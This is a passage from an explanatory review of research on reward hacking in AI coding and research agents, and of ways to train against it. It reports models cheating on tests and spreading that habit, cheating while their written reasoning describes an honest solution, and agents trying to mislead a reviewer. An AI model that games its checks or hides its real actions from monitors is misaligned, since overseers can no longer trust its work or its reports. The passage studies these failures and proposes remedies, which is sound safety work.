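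In another experiment, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 were trained on a wider range of coding tasks without being taught about cheats in advance. The models discovered cheats and used them on some new tasks, but misconduct on the same kinds of unrelated tests stayed near zero. The safest conclusion is that rewarding hacks readily leads to more hacking in similar settings, while how much it spreads to other misconduct depends on the model and on how the training presents the hacks.

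The training also affected how well the models' reasoning explained their actions. Golechha and colleagues rewarded models for passing tests and formatting their reasoning correctly, but not for giving true reasoning. Some models worked through an honest solution in their reasoning and then cheated without mentioning it. This happened more often when the penalty for departing from the original model was stronger, which suggests that the penalty can preserve honest-looking reasoning after the behaviour has changed.

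One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes the training prompt to explicitly justify the bad behaviour. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), this ties the behaviour to an unusual prompt that the model won't see in normal use. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with such a prompt and almost never after researchers removed it. Adding the prompt takes almost no effort, but a model that cheats throughout training gets little practice at solving the problem. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that the protection is only partial in reinforcement learning and reports that Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

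Another remedy directs the learned cheating into an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that the developer removes before using the model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested this in six toy environments with a model of only 135 million parameters. The method reduced cheating more than the other tested methods and still improved the intended skill. In another test, where only half of the prompts allowed cheating, it did about as well as inoculation prompting.

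### Rewarding the habits that a score leaves out

Both remedies limit the damage from a bad reward, but neither trains an agent to explain its work or test its assumptions. To train those habits, a designer has to make the reward depend on them.

The option that needs the least compute is the required paper from the August study, which takes a model's time to write and check but no extra training runs. Chen and colleagues froze each paper before the agent saw any result, so the agent could not invent a motive afterwards. The study didn't compare agents with and without the requirement, so its effect on the research is unknown. The paper also can't explain why a method worked, because the agent writes it before finding out. And since approval is all or nothing, an agent trained under this rule would have no reason to explain more than the checker requires. Some of the study's agents had already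 tried to mislead the reviewer.

A designer could instead have the agent submit written instructions and score what a second agent builds from them. If the first agent's version scores 70 and the rebuilt one scores 62, the reward is 62. The agent then gains from describing every important step, and a lucky seed in its own run no longer helps. Each submission takes roughly twice as much training compute, since the first agent will usually test its own version too. The designer would also need to limit how much code the agent can paste into the instructions. The second agent's mistakes can hide a good idea, as happened in Si and colleagues' experiment when another model wrote the code. The method seems to be untested as a training reward, and it rewards clear instructions more than an understanding of why they work.

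To reward that understanding, a designer could ask the agent to predict the results of ablations. The agent states the probability q that removing a given part will lower the score, and the evaluator runs the ablation and subtracts a penalty:

penalty = (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the score falls and 0 otherwise. If the true chance is 80%, an honest answer of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for answering 0.5. Honesty is therefore the best strategy. The evaluator would have to choose the part at random, or the agent could pick one with an obvious effect. An agent could also add useless parts and correctly predict that they do nothing, so the reward would need a charge for each part.

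At half a GPU-hour per ablation, testing one part in each of 10,000 rollouts would add 5,000 GPU-hours. Testing one rollout in four would cut that to 1,250, but detecting small effects would require repeated seeds, which would raise the total again. Removing parts one at a time can also mislead if two parts do the same job, because the method still works when only one of them is removed. No one seems to have tested this reward directly. Chen and colleagues propose the related idea of training a model to forecast whether a method will work, but mainly to avoid running expensive experiments.

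In a small trial of novelty judges, Chen and colleagues ran two extra searches in which a language model rejected ideas that weren't novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Benchmark scores were at least as good as before, but in the conversational audits the new method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Rejecting an idea before training takes little compute, so a judge is a reasonable way to widen a search. Using one as a training reward would be riskier, because a model could learn to make familiar ideas sound new.

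Questioning the metric is the hardest habit to reward, because doing so requires knowing what is wrong with the metric. A designer could plant flaws in some metrics, such as the Amazon score that improved when groups became uselessly small, and reward an agent for reporting them instead of exploiting them. This method needs no extra training runs if the flaw is visible in the code or the data, but people have to build each case, and the method has the same weaknesses as planting errors in papers.
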